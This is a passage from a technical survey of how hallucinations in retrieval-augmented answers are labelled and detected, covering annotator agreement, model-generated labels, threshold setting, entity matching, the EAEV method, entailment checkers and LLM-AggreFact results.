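Two annotators labelled each sentence in the first third of the data. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. The team then used a statistical model of annotator error to identify the weakest annotators, removed several, and had three people label each remaining sample. Where three independent votes existed, agreement was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, which is well below RAGTruth's figure. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the length of the contexts, which average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's questions.

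Combining sentence labels into one label for the whole answer can raise the error rate. If an answer is labeled unfaithful whenever any of its sentences is, and annotators wrongly mark 3% of supported sentences as unfaithful, a fully supported answer of five sentences has a 14% chance of getting the wrong label.

The prompted judge was 74.9% accurate on TRIVIA+ answers, close to one trained annotator's 77%, though the comparison is loose because people labelled sentences and the judge labelled whole answers. Even a perfect detector would score below 100% against imperfect labels, so label errors account for part of the gap between the best detectors and a perfect score.

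### When people and detectors apply different rules

A detector may agree poorly with human labels because it measures something different from what the labels measure. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers for factual correctness. An answer failed only if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a false specific claim. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.81 on 300 of the answers.

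The team then gave seven judge models the same answers with different instructions. When the prompt asked for faithfulness to the short reference, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of 300 answers written by Llama-3-8B and missed 1 error. A prompt that spelled out factual correctness cut the false alarms to 20 but raised the misses to 13, and kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa rose only from 0.71 to 0.76, apparently because it had already applied the first prompt loosely. Further tests with GPT-5-mini showed that the difference came from the change of rule, not the extra structure in the prompt.

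An entailment model that required the reference to support the whole answer did worst, with a kappa of about 0.05, and almost all of its flags were false alarms. AnswerBART's check against the reference also uses entailment, but its kappa was 0.86. The difference probably comes from what the human labelers were asked. Peshterliev and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct and complete according to the reference, which is close to what two-way entailment tests.

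For answers written from retrieved passages, the risk is the opposite. The detector is meant to check whether the passage supports the answer, as Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge, so a judge that accepts "Flagstaff, Arizona" because it is true will miss unsupported details that RAGTruth's annotators marked. Before comparing two detectors, it is worth checking that both prompts and the annotators' guidelines treat true but unsupported details the same way.

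### Labels made by a language model

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers use a language model to produce labels instead. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects the results by scoring the same detectors against several sets of TRIVIA+ labels. The table gives F1 for a few-shot judge (a model whose prompt includes three examples of past mistakes) and for a small model trained on human labels.

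| Labels used for scoring | Few-shot judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Labels from a language model | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Human labels, 15% replaced by those of selected dissenting annotators | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Human labels, 15% replaced by dissenting votes at random | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Human labels, 15% flipped at random | 0.613 | 0.620 |

The few-shot judge's score appears to jump to 0.93 because the labels it was scored against are almost certainly the plain judge's own verdicts. The language model that made the labels used the plain judge's prompt, and its labels were 74.9% accurate, exactly the plain judge's accuracy. The few-shot judge uses the same prompt with three examples added, so it repeats most of the same mistakes, and scoring against these labels counts each shared mistake as correct.

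The few-shot judge is 73.8% accurate on human labels. If its mistakes were unrelated to those in the language model's labels, the two would agree on about 62% of answers, including those where both were wrong. They agreed on 93%, so they share many of their mistakes. A score against the language model's labels therefore measures how closely one model's judgments match another's.

Ordinary human disagreement lowers F1 less than random label flips do. When Chen and colleagues replaced labels with real dissenting votes, F1 fell by at most 0.06. They suspect that annotators dissent mostly on hard answers, where the detectors are unreliable anyway and errors partly cancel. Random flips also corrupt the labels on easy answers, so random noise is a poor way to imitate human error.

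Noise in the training labels also matters, but only for detectors that learn from many examples. With noisy labels, the trained detector's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, while the few-shot judge stayed within 0.007 of its original score.

### Errors written on request

A cheaper way to get labelled errors is to ask a model to make them. HaluEval, a widely used dataset from 2023, contains answers that GPT-3.5 was told to get wrong. Answers are labelled according to whether an error was requested, so some labels are wrong. The model may fail to produce an error when asked, and the supposedly correct answers may contain errors that nobody requested.

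Such errors are too easy for a detector that trains on them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on each dataset, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.671 on the natural errors in RAGTruth and 0.663 on those in TRIVIA+. When they plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's requested errors formed a separate cluster, while natural errors were mixed in with supported answers. A detector can pick out the requested errors by their style without comparing the answer with the passage.

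Requested errors were no easier for the prompted judge to detect. Its AUROC was 0.815 on HaluEval, where the errors were requested, and 0.825 on RAGTruth. The judge had not trained on HaluEval, so it could not have learned the style, but HaluEval's much shorter contexts, averaging 344 characters, should have helped. Chen and colleagues conclude that requested errors are easier in general because every detector had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval. However, half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, so flagging them all already gives an F1 of 0.67.

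Some collections mix synthetic and natural errors. Arize's *A New Standard for Evaluating Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* presents one with 72,155 samples in seven languages. A single score on a mixed set can hide a detector's failure to recognise natural errors, so the two kinds need separate scores.

### Drawing a sample and labelling it

It is safest to test a detector on answers from the system it will monitor. A random sample of these gives unbiased estimates of every measure, but it may contain few errors. Estimating recall to within about 10 percentage points requires around 100 unsupported answers. If 10% of answers are unsupported, as with AnswerBART, that means labelling about 1,000 answers.

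Labelling a larger share of flagged answers than of accepted ones saves work, provided that the sample includes both and the recall calculation scales each group back to its true size. Suppose a detector flags 600 of 10,000 answers. Annotators read 100 flagged answers and find 50 unsupported, then read 200 accepted ones and find 15 unsupported. At those rates, the detector caught about 300 errors and missed about 705, so its recall is about 30%. Using the unscaled counts would give 50/65, or 77%.

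Answers to the same question tend to share the same difficulties, so they should all go in either the tuning set or the test set. Chen and colleagues split their data by context for this reason. They also picked questions to yield more errors, so their data can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use.

Before labelling starts, the guidelines should define which inferences are acceptable and whether a true detail counts as invented if it is missing from the retrieved passages. Two people label each answer independently, span by span, without seeing the detector's output, and a third settles disagreements. The kappa between the first two, measured before disagreements are settled, indicates how clear the guidelines are. If it is low, rewriting the guidelines will probably help more than adding annotators.

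After scoring, it helps to reread the answers on which the detector and the human labelers disagree, because some of the apparent false alarms will be real errors. Rereading just those answers can only move the labels toward the detector's output, so a random sample of the answers on which they agree needs the same scrutiny.

Once people have checked a language model's labels on a small set of answers, the model can label the rest. Valjakka and colleagues recommend this check and stress that the people doing it must apply the rule the benchmark is meant to measure. A detector built on the same model still needs human labels for its final score.

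### Setting the threshold

The threshold should be chosen on one part of the labelled sample and the score reported on another, because a threshold tuned on the test data also fits its chance patterns. Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect for BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of the reference. On answers from Llama-3-8B, its kappa was 0.39 with the threshold tuned on all the labels and 0.32 with thresholds chosen on separate data. There was no difference on Gemma's answers. Chen and colleagues tuned on the test set for the detectors that return scores, and acknowledge that this may make their F1 values optimistic.

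Maximising F1 is also the wrong goal for many systems. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested seven tools on 483 answers to medical questions and, for three of them, chose the thresholds that maximised F1 on the test data itself. The company's own tool reached 94.4% accuracy, and the other six scored between 53.6% and 62.3%. The post uses the 45% accuracy of flagging everything as its baseline, but accepting everything would score 55%, which is higher than the 53.6% for Vectara's detector. The threshold may be part of the reason, since maximising F1 can mean flagging many correct answers, which lowers accuracy.

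It is better to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as $k$ false alarms, AnswerBART's entailment model has a penalty of $7k + 3$ on the 100 answers. Accepting every answer has a penalty of $10k$, and flagging every answer has a penalty of 90. The model has the lowest penalty only if $k$ is between 1 and about 12. That may be a fair range for parking prices. For drug doses, a miss is probably worse than twelve false alarms, so someone should read every answer.

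When the detector's score is a reliable probability that an answer is unsupported, the same reasoning gives a threshold of $1/(1+k)$, and answers scoring above it are flagged. With $k = 9$, the threshold is 10%. Few detectors produce reliable probabilities without adjustment, so in practice one tries each threshold on the tuning sample and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

A threshold chosen for one answering model may not suit another. For ROUGE-L, which measures wording shared with the reference, Valjakka and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.06 for Llama's answers, 0.07 for Gemma's and 0.03 for Mistral's, which were longer. If a system switches to a model that writes longer answers, it needs a new labelled sample to reset the threshold, even if the detector stays the same.

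## Comparing each place, name and figure with the passage

The simplest detector takes each name and figure in the answer and looks for it in the passage. It is fast, and it shows exactly which words are missing from the passage. Its main weakness is that it checks only whether a detail is present, not what the detail refers to.

It makes sense to check names and figures first because models often get them wrong. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) marked the false details in 157 biographies that ChatGPT had written without passages. These details contained 36.2% of the number words and 30.9% of the proper nouns, but only 11.7% of the prepositions. The share for ordinary nouns, 33.6%, was slightly higher than for proper nouns. The published shares imply that more than half of the false words lay outside names, dates and numbers,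 so even a perfect check of names and figures would have missed much of the false content.

The detector works in four steps:

1. Extract the names, places, dates and numbers from the answer. Software called a named-entity recogniser usually does this by labelling stretches of text as persons, places, dates and so on.
2. Normalise both texts, so that the same detail has the same form in each.
3. Search the passage for each detail.
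4. Flag every detail that has no match.

Most of the difficulty lies in the second step. A plain text search can miss a correct date. In one example from Peshterliev and colleagues, the passage dates Arthur Conan Doyle's death to "July 7th, 1930" and AnswerBART wrote "July 7, 1930". Measurements may need to be converted to the same unit and then compared with some tolerance for rounding. *DelucionQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a collection of labelled answers about a Jeep manual, includes a correct answer that gives the range of a key fob as 66 feet (20 metres). Because 66 feet is about 20.1 metres, a detector that allowed no rounding would reject the pair.

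Allowing small differences between figures can also let errors through. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) describes a news article that reports 1,440 cuts to savings rates in a year and a summary that reports "more than 1,500". The two numbers differ by about 4%, so a detector with a 5% tolerance would accept the summary, although 1,440 is not more than 1,500.

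Matching aliases and abbreviations to names in the passage requires outside knowledge. Without a list that links codes to airports, the detector would flag "BNA" in the human reference answer about parking, although the code is correct.

### Entity precision

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned this check into a score for summaries. Entity precision is the share of names in the generated text that have a match in the source:

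$$\text{prec}_s = \frac{N(h \cap s)}{N(h)}$$

Here $N(h)$ is the number of names in the generated text $h$, and $N(h \cap s)$ is the number of those that match something in the source $s$. A name matches if any part of it, other than words such as "the", appears in the source, so "Barack Obama" in a summary matches "Obama" in an article. Nan and colleagues leave out dates, times and numerals because these vary too much in form to match reliably.

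The table applies their rule to AnswerBART's three errors, next to a stricter detector that requires the full name and also checks numbers.

| Answer | Full names and numbers | Entity precision |
|---|---|---|
| "US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff, Florida" | Flags "Florida" | 2 of 3 names match |
| Parking at Baltimore-Washington International Airport is $10.50 per day | Flags the airport, accepts $10.50 | 1 of 1 |
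| "There are 206 calories in a salad from McDonald's." | Flags nothing | 1 of 1 |

Both methods catch "Florida". They would also flag "Arizona", which agrees with the strict labelling rule in RAGTruth. The wrong airport gets a perfect score for entity precision because the passage contains the words "International Airport". A better rule would ignore generic words such as "airport" and "university" and require the distinctive part of the name to match. It would still miss cases like John Doe and Joe Doe, the altered plaintiff in RAGTruth, because a shared surname is enough for a partial match.

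Nan and colleagues also used the measure to clean training data. In XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, only 79% of the names in the human-written summaries had a match in the article. The summary is usually the article's first sentence, and the rest of the article may not repeat its names. The team removed the examples with unmatched names, about a third of the total, and trained BART on the rest. BART's entity precision rose from 93.6% to 98.2%.

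This experiment comes close to testing whether AnswerBART learned to add states from the rewritten answers in MS MARCO. In news summaries, at least, a model trained on text with fewer unsupported names adds fewer of them. But the same lenient rule filtered the data and scored the result, so the gain doesn't show whether filtering also reduces errors like the wrong airport.

### Agreement with human labels

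Name matching agrees poorly with human verdicts on whole texts. *SummaC* (2021) compares eight detectors on six sets of labelled summaries. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported texts and the share of unsupported texts that a detector classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 50%. A detector that matched names scored 56.8%, and the best method, which uses entailment, scored 74.4%. On summaries from models trained on XSum, the name matcher scored 63.3% and came second, which fits the finding that models trained on XSum learn to add names. It was also the fastest detector, processing 55,900 documents a minute against 433 for the best method.

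Sadat and colleagues tried a looser version of this comparison on answers written from retrieved text. ChatGPT picked out the keywords in each answer, and the detector flagged any answer with more than 20% of its keywords missing from the retrieved text. The detector's F1 for unsupported answers was 0.31. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.55, because 252 of the 671 test answers were unsupported.

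The 20% threshold helps explain this result. If an answer has ten keywords and one is an invented place, only 10% are missing from the passage and the answer passes. A detector for invented details has to flag a single missing keyword, so careful normalisation matters more, because any correct detail that fails to match causes a false alarm.

### Binding a figure to its object

The salad answer passes even the stricter check, because 206 is in the passage. To catch a misattributed figure, a detector has to work out what each number describes and compare that as well. For the salad, this means turning the passage into small records:

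| Object | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Super-size portion of fries | Calories | 486 |
| Regular portion of fries | Calories | 206 |
| Chicken salad without dressing | Calories | 222 |

The answer's record is "salad, calories, 206". The detector would find the passage record with the closest object, the chicken salad, and report that the answer's 206 differs from the passage's 222.

Filling in the records is the hard part. The passage gives 206 calories for "a regular serving", and a reader has to infer from the first half of the sentence that this means a serving of fries. A detector that assigned each number to the nearest food could not settle this, because "fries" is ten words before 206 and "salad" is ten words after it. Similarly, the price in the parking passage follows the words "our daily parking rate", and the company that "our" refers to appears only in the previous sentence.

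In 2021, Nan and colleagues thought errors in the relations between details were much harder to identify than invented names. They judged the available tools for extracting relations too inaccurate for practical use and left the problem to later work.

Zhao and colleagues had already tried to train a model to do part of this for quantities. Their system, HERMAN, covers dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals and other numbers. To create errors, they replaced a quantity in a human-written summary with another of the same type from the article, such as one date with another. Every wrong value therefore appeared in the article, as 206 does in the salad passage, so searching for the number could not expose the error. HERMAN classified about 80% of the summaries correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

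That figure may overstate how well the system works. HERMAN was trained on XSum, where 55% of summaries contain a quantity but fewer than 16% of those in the test set have one that also appears in the article. The original quantities, which Zhao and colleagues labelled as verified, were thus often missing from the article, while the ones swapped in always appeared in it. A model could do well by treating numbers found in the article as suspicious, which is the reverse of what a detector should learn. In a small trial, three volunteers all agreed on the more faithful of two summaries in 19 cases and preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of them, which could easily happen by chance.

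### Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents EAEV, a more elaborate matcher that also compares meanings. EAEV extracts names, numbers and noun phrases from an answer. For each mention $s$, it selects the most relevant stretch of the retrieved text, $e^*$, and compares the two in three ways.

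Identity alignment compares the words:

$$\text{Id}(s, e^*) = \max\left(\mathbb{I}[s \subseteq e^* \text{ or } e^* \subseteq s],\ \text{TSR}(s, e^*)\right)$$

The first term is 1 if one text contains the other and 0 otherwise. TSR, the token set ratio, gives partial credit for shared words. Semantic alignment compares meaning, using the cosine of the angle between numerical vectors that represent the two texts:

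$$\text{Sem}(s, e^*) = \cos\left(f(s), f(e^*)\right)$$

Consistency alignment compares the sets of numbers $N$ in each text, dividing the count of shared numbers by the count of all distinct ones:

$$\text{Con}(s, e^*) = \frac{|N(s) \cap N(e^*)|}{|N(s) \cup N(e^*)|}$$

A weighted sum combines the three:

$$S_{\text{pos}}(s) = w_I\,\text{Id} + w_S\,\text{Sem} + w_C\,(\text{Con} + b\,A)$$

For names, the default weights are 0.45 for identity, 0.45 for meaning and 0.10 for numbers. For numbers, they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. If the evidence contains key terms from the question, $A$ is 1 and the method adds a bonus $b$. If simple pattern rules detect a contradiction, it subtracts a penalty. The result is the support margin.

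The salad answer shows how little of this scoring concerns binding. The best match for "206" is the sentence about fries, which contains the number, so identity is 1. That sentence has two numbers, 486 and 206, and shares one of them with the mention, so consistency is 0.5. A correct answer that a regular portion of fries has 206 calories would get the same two values, because the formulas compare the sentence with "206" alone. The bonus may also apply, since "McDonald's" and "calories" appear in both the question and the sentence about fries. Only the pattern rules could catch the error, and Jia and colleagues describe those as lightweight.

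The wrong airport also gets a partial score. The token set ratio, as commonly implemented, takes the words that two texts share and measures how much of each text they cover. "International" and "Airport" make up half of the wrong name, and the ratio is about 0.67. "Florida" shares no words with the Flagstaff passage.

**The stability test** is meant to expose accidental matches. EAEV recalculates the support after four changes: removing the strongest piece of evidence, removing punctuation and capitals, compressing spaces, and keeping only letters and digits. It then records the lowest value. Jia and colleagues reason that real support, unlike a coincidence, should survive such changes.

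For the salad, the three changes of format do not alter "206". Removing the sentence about fries lowers support for "206", because no other sentence contains the number. But the correct figure, 222, also appears only once, and would lose support in the same way if its sentence were removed. The test therefore penalises details that the passages state only once, whether or not the answer attaches them to the right thing.

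**Aggregation** turns these values into a verdict on the answer. EAEV groups mentions of the same entity, averages the two highest support values, and keeps the worst contradiction and the lowest stability. With $M_e$ as the resulting support margin, $C_e$ as the lowest support under the four changes, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the risk score of an entity is

$$\text{score}(e) = \sigma(-M_e)\,\left(1 - \sigma(C_e)\right)$$

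An answer's score is that of its riskiest entity, so one bad name is enough to flag it. With the default penalty of 1, the score can range only from about 0.07 to 0.37. The score ranks entities by risk but is not a probability.

### How well EAEV performs

Jia and colleagues used the scores from these formulas to tag unsupported details in training answers, then fine-tuned a language model to reproduce each answer with the tags. Every main result comes from this fine-tuned model, not directly from the formulas, so it may also reflect the model's existing language ability. The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth as a percentage. TSV (the strongest baseline) and ReDeEP both use a language model's internal signals.

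| Language model | EAEV, whole answers | TSV | ReDeEP | EAEV, single details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 82.1% | 78.9% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 87.9% | 84.6% | 82.4% | 78.3% |

EAEV leads TSV by 2 to 3 points on whole answers. Some of the other baselines, such as SelfCheckGPT, involve no training, so fine-tuning may account for part of EAEV's larger lead over them. The last column matters more for correcting an answer. With LLaMA2-13B, AUROC is almost 10 points lower for finding the unsupported detail than for flagging the answer.

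Jia and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the LLaMA2-13B version. Removing the stability test lowered the average AUROC over three test sets the most, from 87.6% to 82.0%, while removing the comparison of numbers lowered it to 83.6%. The stability test may help because details that several passages repeat are more often supported, which would make it useful even though it cannot detect misattribution.

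Only RAGTruth, with the gaps already described, has human labels for the answers that EAEV judged. The other two test sets, HotpotQA and DelucionQA, come from *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), which combines twelve existing datasets. For both sets, Friel and colleagues generated new answers with GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku and used GPT-4 to label them. Jia and colleagues describe DelucionQA as human-annotated, which is true of the original dataset by Sadat and colleagues but not of the RAGBench version.

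Friel and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on DelucionQA with the original human labels, and the two agreed on 93% of answers. They also report an F1 of 0.96 for supported answers, which does not show how many unsupported answers GPT-4 missed. They did not make this comparison for HotpotQA.

The DelucionQA test set is also small, with 182 examples. At RAGBench's highest reported error rate of 20%, no more than about 36 of them would be unsupported. That is too few for TSV's 0.2-point lead over EAEV with Qwen2.5-7B, or EAEV's 0.5-point lead over ReDeEP with LLaMA2-7B, to mean much.

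### Inference, arithmetic and false relations

A matcher raises false alarms when an answer correctly infers a name. A passage in which Ali lives in Paris and takes the train to Marseille supports "France" without containing the word. A list of cities and their countries would fix this case, but it could also lead the matcher to accept "France" when a passage is about Paris, Texas.

Calculated numbers cause the same problem, because matching cannot distinguish correct results from wrong ones. An answer based on the McDonald's passage could correctly state that a super-size portion of fries has 280 more calories than a regular one. The detector flags 280 because the number is not in the passage. It would also flag the $50 million in an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), which a model produced by wrongly adding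 two numbers from the retrieved text.

The detector could also accept every sum and difference of two numbers in the passage. For a financial table with 40 numbers, this would add as many as 1,560 acceptable values, and a wrong figure could easily match one of them by chance.

The comparison can also miss an error when every detail is in the passage but the relation between them is false. The false claim that US Airway Express does not fly to Flagstaff would pass because both names match. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, a tax on insurance rises from 6% to 9.5%, but the summary describes the increase as "by 9.5%". The number and the tax both match the passage, but the increase is 3.5 percentage points. Many errors, such as the generalisations that Yu and colleagues marked in RAGTruth, involve no wrong name or number.

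Jia and colleagues illustrate EAEV with an answer that also states a false relation. The question is which of two mountains is taller, and the retrieved text gives 7,821 metres for Masherbrum and 7,823 for Khunyang Chhish. The answer has both heights right but calls Masherbrum the taller. EAEV correctly flags the answer, but it tags "Masherbrum" and the correct height, "7821 m", instead of the wrong word, "taller", which is neither a name nor a number.

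## Using an entailment model to check the whole answer

An entailment model judges a complete statement, so it can in principle reject the claim that Masherbrum is the taller mountain even though every name and number matches the passage. Developers take a network that has already learned from large amounts of text and train it further on sentence pairs with human labels, such as those that Williams and colleagues collected. The network reads the premise and the hypothesis together and produces one number for each label, $z_E$ for entailment, $z_N$ for neutral and $z_C$ for contradiction. A standard formula turns these into probabilities:

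$$P(\text{entailment}) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

An entailment model is trained to give a higher probability to the label that people chose. The detector gives the model the passage as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and flags the answer if the probability of entailment is low.

That probability carries most of the useful information. *SummaC* compared detectors that used different combinations of the three labels. Adding the contradiction score to the entailment score changed balanced accuracy by no more than one percentage point with each of three entailment models.

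### Supported answers that are still wrong

Testing whether the passage entails the answer measures support. Peshterliev and colleagues tested entailment in both directions between the answer and the human reference, which measures correctness and completeness. An answer that doesn't entail the reference may be incomplete, and one that the reference doesn't entail may contain something extra.

For the larger version of AnswerBART, a passage entailed 97.2% of the answers, but only 48.4% were equivalent to the reference. So at least 48.8% of the answers were entailed by a passage but not equivalent to the reference. Peshterliev and colleagues conclude that the model represents its sources correctly but tends to pick the wrong information to answer the question.

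The answer about neon is a clear failure because it gave neon's state instead of its location. Another failure looks more like a fault in the test. The question was what soya foods are. AnswerBART's answer was soybeans and products made from them, such as soymilk and tofu, while the reference answer was that soya foods are a great source of protein. Neither entails the other, but AnswerBART's is arguably better. The 48% therefore probably underestimates the share of useful answers, just as the 97% overestimates the share of supported ones.

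A live system has no reference answer, so it can run only the first test. A high score on that test does not show that the answer addresses the question.

### What a verdict of contradiction requires

The entailment model labelled "US Airway Express flies to Flagstaff, Florida" a contradiction, although the passage names no state. Justifying that label requires the outside fact that Flagstaff is in Arizona. The passage mentions Phoenix, but that is only a hint, since an airline can fly from Arizona to Florida.

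The model may have returned contradiction because it had learned that Flagstaff isn't in Florida, or because it had learned that a place name missing from the premise often goes with contradiction. Changing "Florida" to "Arizona" would help show which, because a model that had learned where Flagstaff is should then stop returning contradiction. A detector that treats neutral and contradiction alike can catch this error even if the model hasn't learned where Flagstaff is.

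Checking the salad answer requires no outside knowledge of this kind, but the model has to link each figure to the right food and compare the answer's salad with the chicken salad in the passage. McDonald's could sell another salad with 206 calories, so a strict reading would label the answer neutral. The model returned contradiction again, so it apparently treated the two salads as the same.

### Whole passages or single sentences

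*SummaC* gives an example of how a whole text can mislead an entailment model. Given a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary, the model put the probability of entailment at 0.91, even though the document did not support the last sentence of the summary. Comparing the sentences in pairs exposed the error. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that document sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, the simpler *SummaC* method scores a summary of $N$ sentences as

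$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

The best matches for the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which gives an average of 0.67. Without the last sentence, the average would be 0.985.

Averaging sentence scores is a poor way to detect invented details in longer answers. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89. Using the lowest score would flag the answer and identify the sentence to check, but a single mistaken low score would cause a false alarm.

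Splitting helped most when the model had trained only on MultiNLI, the sentence pairs from Williams and colleagues. Its balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% on whole texts to 71.2% when it compared each summary sentence with two document sentences at a time. A model that had also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, improved only from 72.1% to 72.5%, which suggests that the right training data can provide much of the same benefit as splitting.

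Splitting a passage can also separate facts that belong together. The parking passage gives the airport and the daily rate in different sentences. Neither sentence alone entails the price of parking at that airport, so a sentence-by-sentence check could wrongly flag a correct answer. Checking against pairs of sentences solves this only if both facts fall in the same pair, and the pairs in *SummaC* do not overlap.

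### The question, several passages and the threshold

An entailment model can hardly check an answer such as "$10.50 a day" without the question. In *Provenance*, Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues (2024) put both into a fixed sentence of the form "The answer to question … is …" and check that. This can also help the model reject supported but irrelevant answers, like the one about neon. In the parking case, the question adds the code BNA, which helps only if the model connects it with Nashville.

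The training data for AlignScore, a checker from 2023, included statements that a language model had written from questions and answers. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) found that many of these statements were poor and that joining the question to the answer worked better.

When there are several passages, the detector has to combine their scores. Sankararaman and colleagues split the sources into sentences, kept the most relevant ones, and compared three ways of combining the scores on HotpotQA. Taking the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81. Taking the lowest gave 0.23 and a weighted average gave 0.25, both far worse than guessing. Most sentences do not contain the answer, so it makes little sense to require support from all of them.

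Taking the highest score across passages adds a chance of wrongly accepting an answer with each passage. It can also reject a correct answer when the supporting facts are spread across several passages. Joining the passages into one premise allows the model to combine facts, but brings back the problem of long inputs.

The threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested several checkers with a fixed threshold, usually 0.5, and again with a threshold tuned for each dataset. The trained version of *SummaC*'s method scored 62.1% with the fixed threshold and 71.3% with tuned ones, while their own checker rose only from 74.7% to 75.1%. A checker as sensitive to the threshold as *SummaC*'s needs to be tuned on labelled answers from the system it will monitor before its verdicts are very reliable.

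### Checkers trained on longer texts

Training on sentence pairs prepares an entailment model badly for checking passages. Peshterliev and colleagues point out that a passage can contain several sentences with contrasting opinions, while both texts in a MultiNLI pair are single sentences. Tang and colleagues add that one sentence of an answer may contain several facts, each of which may depend on more than one sentence of the source. In their example, a summary says that experts reject the airlines' claim that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. The expert in the source rejects the claim about labour problems but accepts the one about weather. A model that detects only the general disagreement will mark the summary as supported.

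AlignScore's developers responded by training on more varied data. According to Wang and colleagues, the training set had 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including question answering, fact verification and summarisation. AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, long enough to hold the whole parking passage, and compares each sentence of the answer with each chunk. It then averages the best score for each sentence, so it has the same weakness with long answers as *SummaC*.

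Wang and colleagues got better results with less data. They cleaned the collection, dropped four datasets that did not help, including MS MARCO, and trained a different network on about a tenth of the examples. Average AUROC across four benchmarks rose from 79.6% to 82.3%.

Tang and colleagues instead created examples that require combining sentences. They started from a claim and had GPT-3.5 split it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only together, and then wrote a document containing the information from all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The parking passage has this structure, since without its first sentence readers can't tell which airport the price applies to. In a second method, the researchers started from real documents, removed one sentence at a time, and used GPT-4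 to check which facts were still supported.

The best version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, was trained on the resulting 14,000 examples and 21,000 older entailment examples. Training it on only the older examples lowered its average balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 59.9%. The synthetic labels matched the researchers' agreed verdicts on only about 80% of a small sample.

Vectara released its own checker, HHEM, in November 2023. It takes two texts and returns a score from 0 to 1. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the model was trained first on entailment data and then on summaries. A later version, HHEM-2.1-Open, dropped the original limit of 512 tokens. PromptLayer, which lists AI models, gives that version a balanced accuracy of 74.3% on RAGTruth's question answering and 64.4% on its summaries. In Vectara's own tests, the newer HHEM-2.3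 did better on every measure.

*Provenance* combines HHEM with a second model that selects relevant text. On MS MARCO questions it reached an AUROC of 0.84, but GPT-3.5 had been asked to write the wrong answers, and natural errors may be harder to detect. On HaluBench, which includes questions from finance and medicine, its accuracy was 65.6%. Sankararaman and colleagues cite published results of 83.1% for Llama-3-8B and 87.9% for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, so the small checker costs less to run but is considerably less accurate.

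### Results on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact is the main shared test for these checkers. Tang and colleagues built it from ten datasets of human-labelled claims, each claim paired with a source text, and its maintainers later added RAGTruth. The headline score is the average balanced accuracy across the datasets. The table shows RAGTruth separately from the original ten because it is easier than most of them and raises the average. The averages for 2025 and 2026 were calculated from the published scores.

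| System | Results published | Average on the original ten | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SummaC*, untrained version | April 2024 | 67.9% | – |
| AlignScore | April 2024 | 70.4% | – |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | April 2024 | 74.7% | – |
| GPT-4 | April 2024 | 75.3% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | October 2025 | 76.7% | 85.9% |
| nimble-v4-max | November 2026 | 78.4% | 90.5% |
| GauntletScore | November 2026 | 78.7% | 87.8% |

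The 2025 result is from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the 2026 results are from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models. By November 2026, the top five systems on the public leaderboard were all "decision models", which answer many kinds of closed question with a probability instead of text. The best systems of 2026 are only about four points ahead of MiniCheck, a small checker from 2024. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck, compared with $107 with GPT-4.

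Some of the remaining gap to a perfect score may come from the labels or the task definition, since scores on ExpertQA, one of the ten datasets, have barely risen. MiniCheck scored 59.0% on it in 2024, and nimble-v4-max scored 60.4% in 2026.

A detector with high balanced accuracy can also raise many false alarms, because most claims are supported. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore caught 90.8% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 15.1% of the supported ones. With 1,269 unsupported claims and 15,102 supported ones, it made about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms, so about a third of its flags were correct. The true share is probably higher, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors.

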